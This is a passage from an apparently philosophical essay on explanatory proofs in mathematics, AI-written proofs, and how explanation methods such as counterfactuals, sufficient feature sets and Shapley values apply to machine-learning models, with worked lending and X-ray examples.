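Steiner published the theory in 1978. Gijsbers quotes his definition, in which an explanatory proof refers to a "characterizing property" of something in the theorem and makes it evident that the result depends on that property. Such a property distinguishes a thing from others in its family, as a right angle distinguishes some triangles from others. If we put a different member of the family into the proof, the theorem should fail, and we should be able to see how the result changes.

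In his message, he applies this to Pythagoras' theorem, using a proof he found in the work of the mathematician George Pólya. A triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5 has an area of 6. A line from the right angle, perpendicular to the longest side, cuts it into two smaller triangles of the same shape, whose longest sides are 3 and 4. When figures have the same shape, their areas are proportional to the squares of their lengths, so the small triangles have areas of 6 × 9/25 = 2.16 and 6 × 16/25 = 3.84, which add up to 6. In general, triangles of the same shape have an area of *ks*², where *s* is the longest side and *k* is a constant. The two small triangles, with longest sides *a* and *b*, fill the large one, with longest side *c*, so *ka*² + *kb*² = *kc*². Cancelling *k* gives *a*² + *b*² = *c*².

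Now suppose we widen the right angle to 120 degrees. If we build triangles of the same shape as the whole on the two shorter sides, they no longer fill it. Calculating the area left over gives the law of cosines,

*c*² = *a*² + *b*² − 2*ab* cos *C*,

where *C* is the angle between *a* and *b*. With sides of 3 and 4, *c*² rises from 25 to 37. So the proof shows that Pythagoras' theorem depends on the right angle and also what happens without one.

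This answers one of Woodward's what-if-things-had-been-different questions. We can't intervene to make the first three odd numbers add up to 10, but we can ask about a different triangle or a different series of numbers. We could also adapt the inductive proof, for example to show that the first *n* even numbers add up to *n*² + *n*, but we would have to find the new formula first.

Philosophers now mostly reject Steiner's theory as a general account. He never defined a family, or said exactly what counts as changing a proof rather than replacing it. Some proofs that seem explanatory are about arbitrary objects, which have no characterising property. Marc Lange also objects that we can tell whether a proof explains its theorem without considering what else a similar proof could show. This seems right about the triangle, since cutting it in two is illuminating even for someone who has never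 heard of cosines.

### A coincidence on a calculator

Lange's own theory, which he set out in *Aspects of Mathematical Explanation* (2014), is that in many cases a proof explains by using a feature of the problem like the one that strikes us in the result. One of his examples uses the keypad of a calculator:

```
7 8 9
4 5 6
1 2 3
```

On the 1–9 grid of a calculator keypad, the three digits in any row, column or main diagonal can be read in either direction and then repeated backwards to make a six-digit number. There are sixteen such numbers, including 123321, 852258 and 357753, and all of them are divisible by 37. We can prove this by dividing each number by 37, but that proof makes the result look like a coincidence.

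A better proof starts from the fact that the three digits always go up or down in equal steps. We can write them as *a*, *a* + *d* and *a* + 2*d*, so the six-digit number is

111,111*a* + 12,210*d* = 37 × (3,003*a* + 330*d*).

The result is striking because all sixteen numbers share a property, and this proof derives that property from another one they share. Both proofs are valid and have the same conclusion, so anything the second adds must be something other than a better guarantee that the conclusion is true.

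The striking feature can also be a symmetry. The equation *x*² − 2*x* + 5 = 0 has the solutions 1 + 2*i* and 1 − 2*i*, where *i* is a square root of −1. If the coefficients of a polynomial equation are real numbers, any solutions that aren't real come in pairs like this. We can prove this by algebraic manipulation, but Lange thinks the reason is that the rules of complex arithmetic stay the same if we swap *i* and −*i* everywhere. The swap doesn't affect an equation with real coefficients, so it must turn each non-real solution into another solution.

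On Lange's theory, it makes sense to ask why a theorem holds, beyond asking for a proof, only if something about the theorem strikes us. D'Alessandro doubts this, because some facts look like coincidences until somebody finds a deep reason for them. Lange could reply that these facts become striking at that point. But then discovering the reason would make them striking, and we would still want to know what made it a reason.

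### Starting from five

Philosophers disagree about whether inductive proofs explain, and for a long time they mostly exchanged intuitions about it. Lange (2009), in *Why proofs by mathematical induction are generally not explanatory*, tries to settle the question without relying on any theory of mathematical explanation. He points out that an induction doesn't have to start at 1. For the odd numbers, we could start at 5, by checking that 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 9 = 25. The step we already have takes us upwards from there. To go down, we take away the last odd number, 2*n* − 1:

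*n*² − (2*n* − 1) = (*n* − 1)².

An induction that starts at 5 and works both up and down proves the theorem for every number, just as the usual proof starting at 1 does. Lange thinks the two proofs differ only in where they start, so if either is explanatory, both are. But then the case of 1 would help explain the case of 5 in the usual proof, and the case of 5 would help explain the case of 1 in the other. Explanations can't run in a circle, so Lange concludes that neither proof explains the theorem.

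If the usual proof explains the general theorem, Lange argues, it also explains the particular case of 5, because whatever explains a general fact also explains its instances. Coulomb's law, for example, explains the strength of the electric field at every distance from a long charged wire, so it explains the strength at 5 centimetres.

In *Mathematical induction and explanation*, Baker (2010) argues that the two proofs aren't equally good. The one that starts at 5 has three parts instead of two, and there is some evidence that dividing a proof into more cases makes it less explanatory. For example, we can prove that every even number from 4 to 198 is the sum of two primes by checking all 98 of them, but this doesn't explain why. Baker also shows that an inductive proof can have only two parts if it starts at 1 and goes up one number at a time. He compares the extra downward step to the spell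 on the hexed salt, because neither is needed.

This weakens Lange's argument, which is all Baker claims to do. It doesn't show that the usual proof explains anything, because the most economical proof might still start from a case of no special importance. Lange admits that his argument won't persuade people who think that 1 really is prior to the other numbers, perhaps because they are somehow composed of it. Dougherty (2017), in *What inductive explanations could not be*, replies that the two proofs present the same explanation in different ways. If so, they aren't rivals and there is no circle.

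In the picture of nested squares, we can count the borders of a finished square without treating any size as the starting point. Lange's argument might also seem to threaten the picture if we think of it as starting with one dot and adding borders, since we could as easily start with the five-by-five square and add borders or peel them off. Perhaps the picture's advantage is that it doesn't need a starting point, rather than that it is visual.

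### Theorems that explain without their proofs

The number 12 isn't the sum of two squares. One explanation uses a theorem about primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, such as 3, 7 and 11. A number is the sum of two squares if and only if each of these primes appears an even number of times in its prime factorization. Since 12 = 2 × 2 × 3, the prime 3 appears only once.

This example comes from a book that states the theorem without proof and says that the theorem explains the fact about 12. In *Mathematical Explanation Beyond Explanatory Proof*, D'Alessandro collects many such remarks by mathematicians. He uses them to attack what he calls "proof chauvinism", the view that all or most mathematical explanations essentially involve explanatory proofs.

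This explanation still includes a derivation, because we derive the fact about 12 from the theorem in a couple of lines. But it shows that the theorem can explain something even if we don't have a proof of it. Similarly, we can understand why we never see the far side of the moon without knowing why the moon's rotation and orbital periods match.

Lange gives an example that is further from an ordinary proof. The derivative of a sum of finitely many functions is the sum of their derivatives, but this sometimes fails for infinitely many functions. Mathematicians explain the difference by pointing out that a simple proof of the finite rule relies on taking the smallest of several positive numbers, and an infinite collection may not have a smallest one. They accept this as an explanation even though it shows only that one proof fails in the infinite case, not that the rule does.

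### Four colours

According to the four colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by using a computer to check a very large number of cases. The current proof has 1,476 cases, according to a count by Baker that D'Alessandro quotes.

The graph theorist Paul Seymour calls this proof unsatisfying and wants to know the "real" reason why the theorem is true. He objects partly to the computer, but he also wants to know what about flat maps makes four colours enough. Somebody who checked every case by hand still wouldn't know. That check would be like doing the sixteen divisions by 37, only much longer.

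Seymour discusses a possible reason, which Hugo Hadwiger conjectured in 1943. We can turn a map into a network by putting a point in each country and joining the points of neighbouring countries with lines. Five points that are all joined to one another would need five colours, but we can't draw them on a flat sheet without lines crossing. Hadwiger's conjecture also covers networks that don't fit on a flat sheet. He conjectured that *t* colours are enough for any network that we can't reduce to *t* + 1 points, all joined to one another, by deleting points and lines and merging joined points. The four colour theorem follows from the case where *t* is 4.

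Nobody has proved Hadwiger's conjecture for every *t*, or has much idea what a proof would look like. D'Alessandro takes Seymour to be suggesting that if the conjecture is true, it explains the four colour theorem. This is a problem for Lange, who thinks that a theorem can explain its instances only if it has a proof that treats them all alike. Lange might reply that mathematicians expect the conjecture to have such a proof. If it turned out to be true for a different reason for each value of *t*, the four colour theorem might seem as mysterious as before. D'Alessandro doubts that this would change anybody's mind.

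### Proofs written by machines

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) announced that one of the company's AI systems had solved a problem about the equations that describe how fluids flow. The proof is meant to show that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* describes the flow as a vortex that spins faster and faster while its total energy stays finite. At the time, it reported that nobody had independently verified the proof and that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, hadn't accepted it.

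OpenAI also published a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that few mathematicians thought the proof was wrong, because the Lean code had compiled. But those who had tried to read the 166-page manuscript had learned very little. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that it doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine.

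A Lean proof includes every step, so it is the kind of complete derivation that Hempel took as the standard when he compared explanations with proofs. Filling in the steps has given mathematicians better grounds for believing that the fluid breaks down, but it has not helped them understand why. They can have those grounds without following any of the steps, provided they trust the checker and agree that the formal statement captures the original problem. They are much like someone who believes on Doctor Smith's word that Susan will catch measles.

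On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), the company withdrew three the next day because of a sign error in a proof, and fourteen others have been revised. About 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean version, so most still lack a complete machine check. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that mathematicians haven't confirmed the claims about famous problems and the advisory group OpenAI consulted hasn't endorsed the findings. It is too early to say how many of the proofs are correct.

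It is also too early to say how many of them explain anything. Seymour objects to the four colour proof because it consists of a huge number of separate cases, and better writing wouldn't change that. But Gómez-Serrano thinks the Navier–Stokes proof could help the field after "some serious re-writing", which suggests that it may contain an explanation nobody has extracted yet. If explanatory information can exist before anyone has it, as Lewis thought, the proof might already explain the result. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos would presumably say that it doesn't yet explain the result to anyone.

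Tristan Buckmaster of New York University was working on a related problem with a colleague at Anthropic, and he rushed out his own results after OpenAI's announcement. He had also relied heavily on AI. He told NPR that his paper wasn't very well written either, but that "at least the introduction has all the key ideas". The introduction may be the part that other mathematicians most want to read, even though it doesn't prove anything.

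## What is there to explain about a model's output?

The system behind the Navier–Stokes manuscript produced an argument for its conclusion, but most learned models return only a label or a number. People who ask for an explanation of that output may want different things.

In 2021, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reported that networks they had trained to detect covid-19 in chest X-rays relied on some odd features, a case described by Oh and Jin (2026) in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output, picked out the edges of the images, the outline of the heart, and the laterality marker, which labels the left or right side of the body. When the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the output changed far more than when they swapped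 a random patch of the same size.

Suppose that one of these networks labels a patient's X-ray positive, partly because of the marker. We could ask four questions about this:

- *Why did the network give this output?* Partly because of the marker in this image.
- *Why does it behave as it does over many images?* It generally relies on markers and other features that have nothing to do with the disease, which is why the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.
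- *Why did training produce such a network?* The positive and negative X-rays came from different sources, so features of the source helped the network fit its training examples.
- *Why is the world as the output says?* If the patient has covid-19, she has it because she caught a virus.

The last question has an answer only if the output is correct. If the patient is healthy, there is no infection to explain, but we can still ask the other three questions about the mistake.

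### Answering the wrong question

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that methods for explaining AI by default explain the model, not the world, but often lead users to believe that the system has real insight into what it predicts. Users can mistake an explanation of the output for an explanation of the disease even if a network that detects covid-19 in X-rays relies only on the lungs. Cloudy patches in the lungs might explain why the network labelled an X-ray positive, but they don't explain the infection, because the infection caused them. Saying that the patient has covid-19 *because* her lungs are cloudy is the same mistake as explaining a flagpole's height by its shadow.

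We can also explain a decision without being able to explain the facts it relies on. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Buijsman points out that they could still explain why they prescribed it, for example by saying that it had helped patients with similar symptoms.

An explanation of one of a model's outputs may not apply to another. In the toy loan model, an applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 1 gets the loan, but would be refused with a debt of 2. For a second applicant with the same income and a debt of 3, raising the debt to 4 makes no difference, because the score is −0.5 either way. So "more debt would change the outcome" is true of the first applicant but not the second.

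Facts about training usually explain a model's general behaviour better than they explain a single output. In *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) trained a network to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, using slides from one Dutch hospital. On new slides from that hospital, the network gave a random patch with cancer a higher probability of cancer than a random patch without it about 98 per cent of the time. At a second hospital, which stained its slides differently, the figure was 94 per cent. They infer that training had selected for patterns peculiar to the first hospital's slides as well as patterns of the disease. This would explain why the network does slightly worse elsewhere, but it wouldn't explain why the network flagged a particular patient's tissue.

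### Can an explanation be too complicated?

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that a network does not become less explainable as it gets more complex, contrary to what many people assume. They argue that Hempel's two models, Salmon's later causal theory and the new mechanists' account apply to neural networks as they would to anything else in science.

Their example is a network that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density, which is a risk factor for cancer. In tests, it agreed with expert assessments 77 per cent of the time. To explain one classification in Hempel's deductive way, we derive it from the network's weights and connections, the numbers that make up the image, and the rule that an image goes into the most probable category. To explain why the network is usually accurate, we can use his statistical model, with the training procedure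 and the training images as premises. These explanations answer different questions, and neither explains why a particular woman has dense breasts.

A causal explanation of the network describes how signals pass from layer to layer, and a mechanistic explanation describes what its parts do and how they fit together. Erasmus and colleagues argue that making any of these explanations more complex doesn't stop it from being an explanation. If a conclusion follows from a law and some facts, it still follows when we replace the law with a hundred laws that together entail that law, and a mechanism with a million parts is still a mechanism.

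They think the earlier calculation already explains deductively why the loan applicant with a debt of 3 was refused, and that explaining a large network's output just takes a longer derivation.

Hempel's deductive model requires an explanation to include a law, and Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, doubt that a network's configuration is one. The loan formula passes Goodman's test, since we can use it to work out what score the applicant would have got with a smaller debt. But it applies only to one bank's program and changes whenever somebody retrains the program, which makes it a strange sort of law. Woodward's theory avoids this problem because it requires only that we know what would happen if we changed the inputs.

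Irrelevant detail is a more serious problem. Erasmus and colleagues say that adding a premise about hexing to an explanation of why salt dissolves makes the explanation worse but doesn't destroy it. They also say that the complexity of an accurate network isn't irrelevant in the way that the hex is. But some of that complexity probably is irrelevant in that way. The toy model refuses anyone with an income of 4 and a debt of 1.75 or more, so it made no difference to the refusal that this applicant's debt was exactly 3. Strevens would replace "exactly 3" with "at least 1.75". The full derivation for a large network presumably contains many such details, and someone who had the whole derivation might still not know which details mattered.

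Others think an explanation fails if nobody can understand it. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) accepts that a full specification of a model and its training data might be a complete explanation, but points out that no human could understand it. According to *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025), a good explanation of an AI system has to fit the recipient's mental model (roughly, their picture of how the system behaves).

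Erasmus and colleagues reply that understanding requires an explanation but also depends on the person, so a radiologist may fail to understand an explanation that an engineer can. Someone who can't understand an explanation needs an *interpretation*, their name for producing a more understandable explanation from the original. For instance, suppose a network has learned to return the absolute value of any number. If we care only about positive numbers, we can say that it returns its input unchanged. This is simpler and still true, but it covers fewer cases.

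This disagreement is partly verbal. Using Lewis's distinction between explanatory information and the act of explaining, both sides can agree that the printout contains the information and that handing it to the patient fails as an act of explaining. But Erasmus and colleagues also deny that a mechanism is itself the explanation, because every existing network would then automatically be explainable, which isn't what people want when they ask for explainable AI. They could make the same objection to treating a derivation as an explanation when nobody can follow it.

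### Faithful and plausible explanations

If the full derivation is useless to most people, somebody has to simplify it, and the simplified account may be wrong about the model. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an account describes the way the model produces its output. *Plausibility* is how convincing readers find the account. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers should distinguish such criteria more clearly and treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because an all-or-nothing standard may be impossible to meet.

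If a written note attributed the covid-19 network's output to cloudiness in the lower lungs, a doctor would find this plausible, but it would be unfaithful if the marker had determined the output. In that case, a note attributing the output to the marker would be more faithful, although a doctor might take it for a software error. The complete record of the network's arithmetic would be entirely faithful, but hardly anybody would find it convincing.

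Neither property guarantees that the output is correct, since we can give a faithful account of how a network made a mistake.

Readers can judge an explanation's plausibility for themselves, but its faithfulness has to be tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires a test that could refute the explanation. Swapping the markers was such a test, because the output might have stayed the same. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes another test, which checks whether seeing the explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do with similar inputs.

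This second test is practical, but an account can pass it without being faithful. Suppose someone says the network calls an X-ray positive when it comes from a certain hospital. If that hospital uses a distinctive marker, this explanation will help us predict the outputs. But the network never receives the hospital's name, and the prediction might fail if a technician put the same marker on an image from elsewhere. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that different tests rely on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

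### Evidence about the world

Scientists often want more than a faithful account of a model, because they hope to use the model to learn about a disease or the climate. Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that this is limited mainly by *link uncertainty*, her term for a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than by the model's complexity.

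She starts with the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which uses two types of coin on a checkerboard. If more than 70 per cent of a coin's neighbours are of the other type, it moves to the nearest empty square. After enough moves, the board is segregated. The model shows how segregation *could* arise from fairly mild preferences, which makes it a "how-possibly" explanation. To explain how a real city became segregated, we also need evidence about why its residents moved, which following every coin around the board wouldn't give us.

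Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers about equally opaque. One identifies melanoma from photographs of moles. Dermatologists already know a lot about how a mole's appearance is connected with cancer, so she thinks the network can help us understand why a mole needs a biopsy. Another, called deep patient, predicts diseases from medical records, and here the link is weaker. It did surprisingly badly at predicting diabetes without complications. Its designers suspected the reason was that doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test does little to predict who will develop it. Sullivan thinks this suggests that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests.

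The third network guesses people's sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Given five photographs of each person, it could tell a gay person from a straight one 91 per cent of the time for men and 83 per cent for women. Its designers took this as support for a theory that sexual orientation depends on exposure to hormones before birth. But they also noted that the network used grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with those hormones. Sullivan concludes that the network doesn't help us understand the origins of sexual orientation at all, however accurate it is.

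The comparison shows that evidence about the link matters, but it doesn't show that opacity is irrelevant. To show that, we would need to compare networks with equally good links but different degrees of opacity. We also know that the third network has a bad link partly because somebody found out what it relies on. Sullivan allows for this, since she thinks that we need some high-level knowledge of how a network works and that saliency maps can help provide it. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, go further and hold that we always need to understand some of a model's structure or behaviour before we can relate it to what we know about the world. In the melanoma case, much of the understanding seems to come from dermatology rather than from the network.

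### Two good links and a bad inference

Suppose the link is as good as testing can make it. A scientist might then reason as follows:

1. The model reliably predicts the phenomenon.
2. This explanation faithfully describes how the model works.
3. So the phenomenon works as the explanation describes.

Oh and Jin argue that this inference fails even if the model is perfectly reliable and the explanation perfectly faithful. We check reliability by comparing the model's outputs with what happens, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither check involves comparing how the model works with how the phenomenon works. Oh and Jin support this argument with three cases.

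In the first case, the saliency maps correctly showed that the networks relied on the laterality markers, but nothing in the maps distinguished a marker from a sign of disease. To tell them apart, the researchers had to know where the images came from and what radiologists look for. The mistake was at least detectable, because the networks did badly at new hospitals.

In the second case, the misleading feature accompanies the disease everywhere that anybody can test. Oh and Jin suggest that a patient's position during the X-ray may be such a feature. Imagine one network that relies on signs of disease and another that relies on positioning. If sick and healthy patients always lie differently, the networks will agree about every patient. Testing at more hospitals will help only if some sick and healthy patients at one of them lie the same way. We could distinguish the networks by testing them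 on a sick patient in a healthy patient's position, but we would have to create that case, perhaps by altering an image, or find a ward that positions everybody alike. Either way, we would already need to know something about the disease or the ward.

A faithful explanation is more useful here than this might suggest. It would show that one network relied on positioning and the other on signs of disease, so anyone who knew that positioning isn't a symptom could tell which network to distrust. Oh and Jin would say, correctly, that this knowledge comes from outside the model, but doctors usually have it.

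In the third case, the model is right about every possible input and relies on nothing misleading, but its internal structure could still differ from that of the phenomenon. Suppose a builder lays one tile on the first day, three on the second, five on the third, and so on. After *n* days there are *n*² tiles. One model predicts the total by adding up the first *n* odd numbers, and another by multiplying *n* by itself. Both are always right, and we can describe both faithfully, but only the first reaches the total the way the builder does. If we had only the second model, we might conclude that he lays his tiles in *n* rows of *n*.

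Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation of a model could describe the phenomenon correctly if we design the model so that it has to share the phenomenon's causal structure. But the designer would have to know or assume that structure beforehand, so we wouldn't have learned it from the model. They still think that scientists can use explanations of models to suggest hypotheses, provided that other theories or experiments support taking them seriously.

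Part of Oh and Jin's argument goes too far. They say that a scientist who happened to have the first tile model would believe something true about the builder only by luck, because she would have had equally good credentials with the second model and believed something false. They conclude that the credentials can't justify her belief. But evidence can justify a belief even if it is sometimes misleading. For example, a medical test with a few false positives can still justify a diagnosis. Justification depends on how often the evidence misleads us, so Oh and Jin also need the claim, which they take from Sullivan's later work, that learned models *ordinarily* track things through structures unlike those of the things themselves. Whether that is true in a particular field is a factual question that we can't settle with the tile models.

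## Which methods explain a single prediction?

Researchers have proposed many methods for explaining a single output, such as the label on one X-ray. Most return a set of features that were enough to produce the output, a change to the input that would have produced a different output, or a score for each feature. If a model's rule is simple enough, we can work out all three by hand.

Suppose a lender's model uses this rule:

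refuse = (late payments and high debt) or no job

One applicant has late payments, high debt and no job, and the model refuses him.

### Facts that guarantee the refusal

The model's output is a refusal if he has no job, whatever his debts and payment record, or if he has both late payments and high debt, whether or not he has a job. So {no job} and {late payments, high debt} are each enough for a refusal, and neither contains a smaller set that is enough.

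Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) give the general definition in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. A set of features is *sufficient* for an output if every possible input with the same values for those features gets the same output. A sufficient set is *minimal* if this guarantee fails whenever we take a feature out. A minimal sufficient set is usually called an "abductive explanation".

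*Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) describes finding an explanation by starting with all the features and trying to remove them one at a time. If we try "no job" first, we can remove it because the other two facts still guarantee refusal, but we then can't remove either of those. If we try "late payments" first, we can remove it and then "high debt", which leaves "no job". So the order in which we try the features determines which explanation we get, and the definition doesn't favour either one.

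This is close to Hempel's deductive account, with the model's rule in place of a law.

Requiring the set to be minimal also excludes some of the irrelevant premises that Hempel's account allows. Suppose the model also receives the day of the week but ignores it, and the man applied on a Tuesday. The model refuses every jobless person who applies on a Tuesday, so we can derive his refusal from that generalisation, just as we can derive that hexed salt dissolves. But {no job, Tuesday} isn't minimal, because {no job} is sufficient. We can't keep Tuesday in the set by choosing a generalisation that mentions it, because we test each set against the whole model.

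Minimality doesn't exclude everything we might want to exclude, though. Imagine a program that predicts no pregnancy for anyone who is male or takes birth control pills. For the man who takes his wife's pills, {male} and {takes the pills} are both minimal sufficient sets. The pills may well be part of why the program made its prediction, but they don't explain why he isn't pregnant.

A similar problem can arise even when we only want to explain the output. The lender's program might check first whether the man has a job and, finding that he doesn't, refuse him without reading his debts or payment record. Those facts would still guarantee refusal, but they would have played no part in this one, like the atom bomb that arrives after saboteurs have destroyed the bridge. A program that checked the debts first would have the same sufficient sets, because the sets depend only on which outputs go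 with which inputs. So sufficient sets give us a derivation, but it may not follow the causes, which Strevens requires it to do.

### Changes that would reverse the decision

The applicant may be more interested in what would have got him the loan. He would have needed at least two changes, a job and either lower debt or a clean payment record. A job alone wouldn't have been enough, because he would still have had late payments and high debt. Without a job, neither lower debt nor a clean record would have been enough.

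An answer of this kind is a *counterfactual explanation*. An example is "If you had had a job and less debt, the model would have approved the loan." Formally, we look for a set of features that we can change to get a different output while holding the rest fixed, where changing only some of them would not be enough.

Counterfactual explanations match Woodward's account because they answer what-if-things-had-been-different questions about the model by intervening on its inputs. The lending example is difficult for the same reason as Alice's tan when she had been to both Rome and the salon. If we tested each fact only by whether the output would have been different without it, we would conclude that none of the three mattered.

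Létoffé and colleagues describe a neat connection between these changes and the sufficient sets. To reverse the decision, we have to break every guarantee of refusal, so we must change at least one fact in each sufficient set:

- sufficient sets: {no job} and {late payments, high debt}
- smallest changes: {no job, late payments} and {no job, high debt}

If we know all the sets in either list, we can work out the other list. So complete explanations of a model's output, whether of Hempel's kind or Woodward's, would contain the same information about which features matter. In practice people receive only one item, so it matters which list it came from. An applicant told only that he had no job might reasonably but wrongly think that finding one would get him the loan.

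The main weakness of a counterfactual explanation is that there are usually several, and the definition doesn't distinguish useful ones from useless ones. One might require the man to have paid last year's bills on time, which he can no longer do. In real life, changing one input may also change others. If the man found a job, he might pay off some of his debt as a result, and so get the loan after making only one change himself. For images, the smallest change may mean nothing to a person. Létoffé and colleagues point out that these changes are closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has altered, often imperceptibly, to get a different output. Such a change would be no use to a doctor, even though it correctly answers a what-if question about the network.

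Early critics of explainable AI thought the field should pay more attention to questions like the applicant's. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) observed that most methods of the time approximated a complicated model with a simple one, often only in the neighbourhood of a single case. They compared these approximations to Newtonian physics, which is useful to people who know its limits but can mislead others. One of their examples, borrowed from a survey by Tim Miller, is a creature with six legs and four wings, which you take to be a bee. If you are told it has three wings, you will probably think it is a bee that has lost one. If you are told it has two, you may decide it is a fly. No single weight for "number of wings" describes this. Weights found by changing one fact at a time wouldn't describe the lending decision either, because all three would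 be zero.

### Dividing up the refusal

Shapley values avoid this problem by considering changes in combination. They come from game theory, where they are used to divide a group's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features, and the winnings are the model's output. SHAP, the best-known tool for scoring features, is based on Shapley values.

Let *v*(*S*) be the output we get, or expect, when we keep only the facts in the set *S*. If there are *n* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

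φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ],

where the sum is over every set *S* that doesn't contain *i*, and |*S*| is the number of features in *S*. This is less forbidding than it looks. We add the features one at a time, in every possible order, and take the average of how much the output changes when we add *i*.

We still have to decide what the applicant is like before we add anything, which is the *baseline*. Suppose that we start with somebody who has none of the three problems, and count a refusal as 1 and a loan as 0. In each order, exactly one fact turns the loan into a refusal:

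| Order | Fact that causes the refusal |
|---|---|
| no job, late payments, high debt | no job |
| no job, high debt, late payments | no job |
| late payments, no job, high debt | no job |
| high debt, no job, late payments | no job |
| late payments, high debt, no job | high debt |
| high debt, late payments, no job | late payments |

So "no job" scores 4/6, or 2/3, and the others score 1/6 each.

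SHAP normally starts from an average instead. It takes *v*(*S*) to be the expected output for inputs that share the facts in *S*. Suppose that each fact is true of half of all applicants, independently of the others, like a fair coin flip. The model then refuses 5/8 of applicants. It refuses 3/4 of those with late payments, 3/4 of those with high debt, and everybody with no job or with both of the other problems. The formula gives

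no job: 1/3 × 3/8 + 1/6 × 1/4 + 1/6 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 0 = 5/24

late payments: 1/3 × 1/8 + 1/6 × 1/4 = 1/12

and high debt also gets 1/12. The scores add up to 3/8, which is the difference between this refusal and the average output. The model and the applicant are the same as before, but the score for "no job" has fallen from 2/3 to about 0.21, and it is now two and a half times the others instead of four times.

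Neither set of scores is wrong. The first compares the man with an applicant who has no problems, and the second compares him with the average applicant, so the baseline works somewhat like van Fraassen's contrast class. But someone who sees only the scores may not know which baseline was used.

Shapley values don't fit any of the philosophical accounts cleanly. We can't derive the refusal from them, so they aren't explanations of Hempel's kind. They don't answer Woodward's questions either. A score of 2/3 for "no job" doesn't mean that a job would have taken the man two thirds of the way to a loan, since on its own it would have made no difference. To see how much is missing, consider a lender with a different rule:

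refuse = no job and (late payments or high debt)

With the problem-free baseline, the scores for the same applicant are again 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, even though under this rule finding a job would have got him the loan. The coin-flip baseline distinguishes the rules, because "no job" scores 11/24 under the new one. Salmon's early account is perhaps the closest to Shapley values, as it also explains by changes in probability, but it keeps the probabilities separate, whereas a Shapley value averages them into one number. Schuster and Boge think SHAP can sometimes point to possible causes, which somebody then has to confirm by experiment.

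A Shapley value can also be zero for the only feature that matters. Létoffé and colleagues describe a model with two inputs, *A* and *B*, each of which is 0 or 1. If *A* is 1, the output is 1 whatever *B* is. If *A* is 0, the output is 1.5 when *B* is 1 and −0.5 when *B* is 0. Suppose both inputs are 1, so *A* alone guarantees the output. If all four combinations are equally likely, the average output is 0.75. Adding *A* first raises the expected output by 0.25, to 1, and adding *B* then changes nothing. Adding *B* first raises it by 0.5, to 1.25, and adding *A* then lowers it by 0.25. The Shapley value averages each input's effect over the two orders, so *A* scores 0 and *B* scores 0.25.

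Most people wouldn't take "the importance of *A*" to mean this, although it may be the right answer to a question about averages, as defenders of SHAP could say. *The Explanation Game* (2025) shows how to construct such cases by choosing a model's output values to produce the desired scores. The problem can also arise without unusual output values. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that for any even number of features from four upwards, there is a yes-or-no rule for which SHAP gives a relevant feature a score of zero and an irrelevant feature a nonzero score. These proofs show that such models exist, but not how often people train them.

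Létoffé and colleagues want to keep the Shapley formula but base *v* on sufficient sets instead of averages. A simple way to do this is to let *v*(*S*) be 1 if *S* guarantees the output and 0 otherwise. Then *A* scores 1 and *B* scores 0. The lending example again gives 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, this time without a baseline.

### Testing the scores

We could check the lending scores because we knew the rule. Nobody knows a large network's rule in any useful form, so researchers have looked for indirect tests.

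In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a sanity check for saliency maps. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting with the layers nearest the output, and looked at whether the maps changed. A map that stays the same can't depend on what the network learned. Some popular methods failed, and their maps looked much like the output of a program that finds edges in the image. The check can rule out a method, but a method that passes may still give the wrong scores, as the example with *A* and *B* shows.

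There are also limits to what we can learn from feature scores when the method that produces them is *complete* and *linear*, as *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows. A method is complete if the scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline average. It is linear if, whenever a model only adds up separate contributions from its features, each feature gets the score it would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. Integrated Gradients adds up the slope of the output along a path from the baseline to the input.

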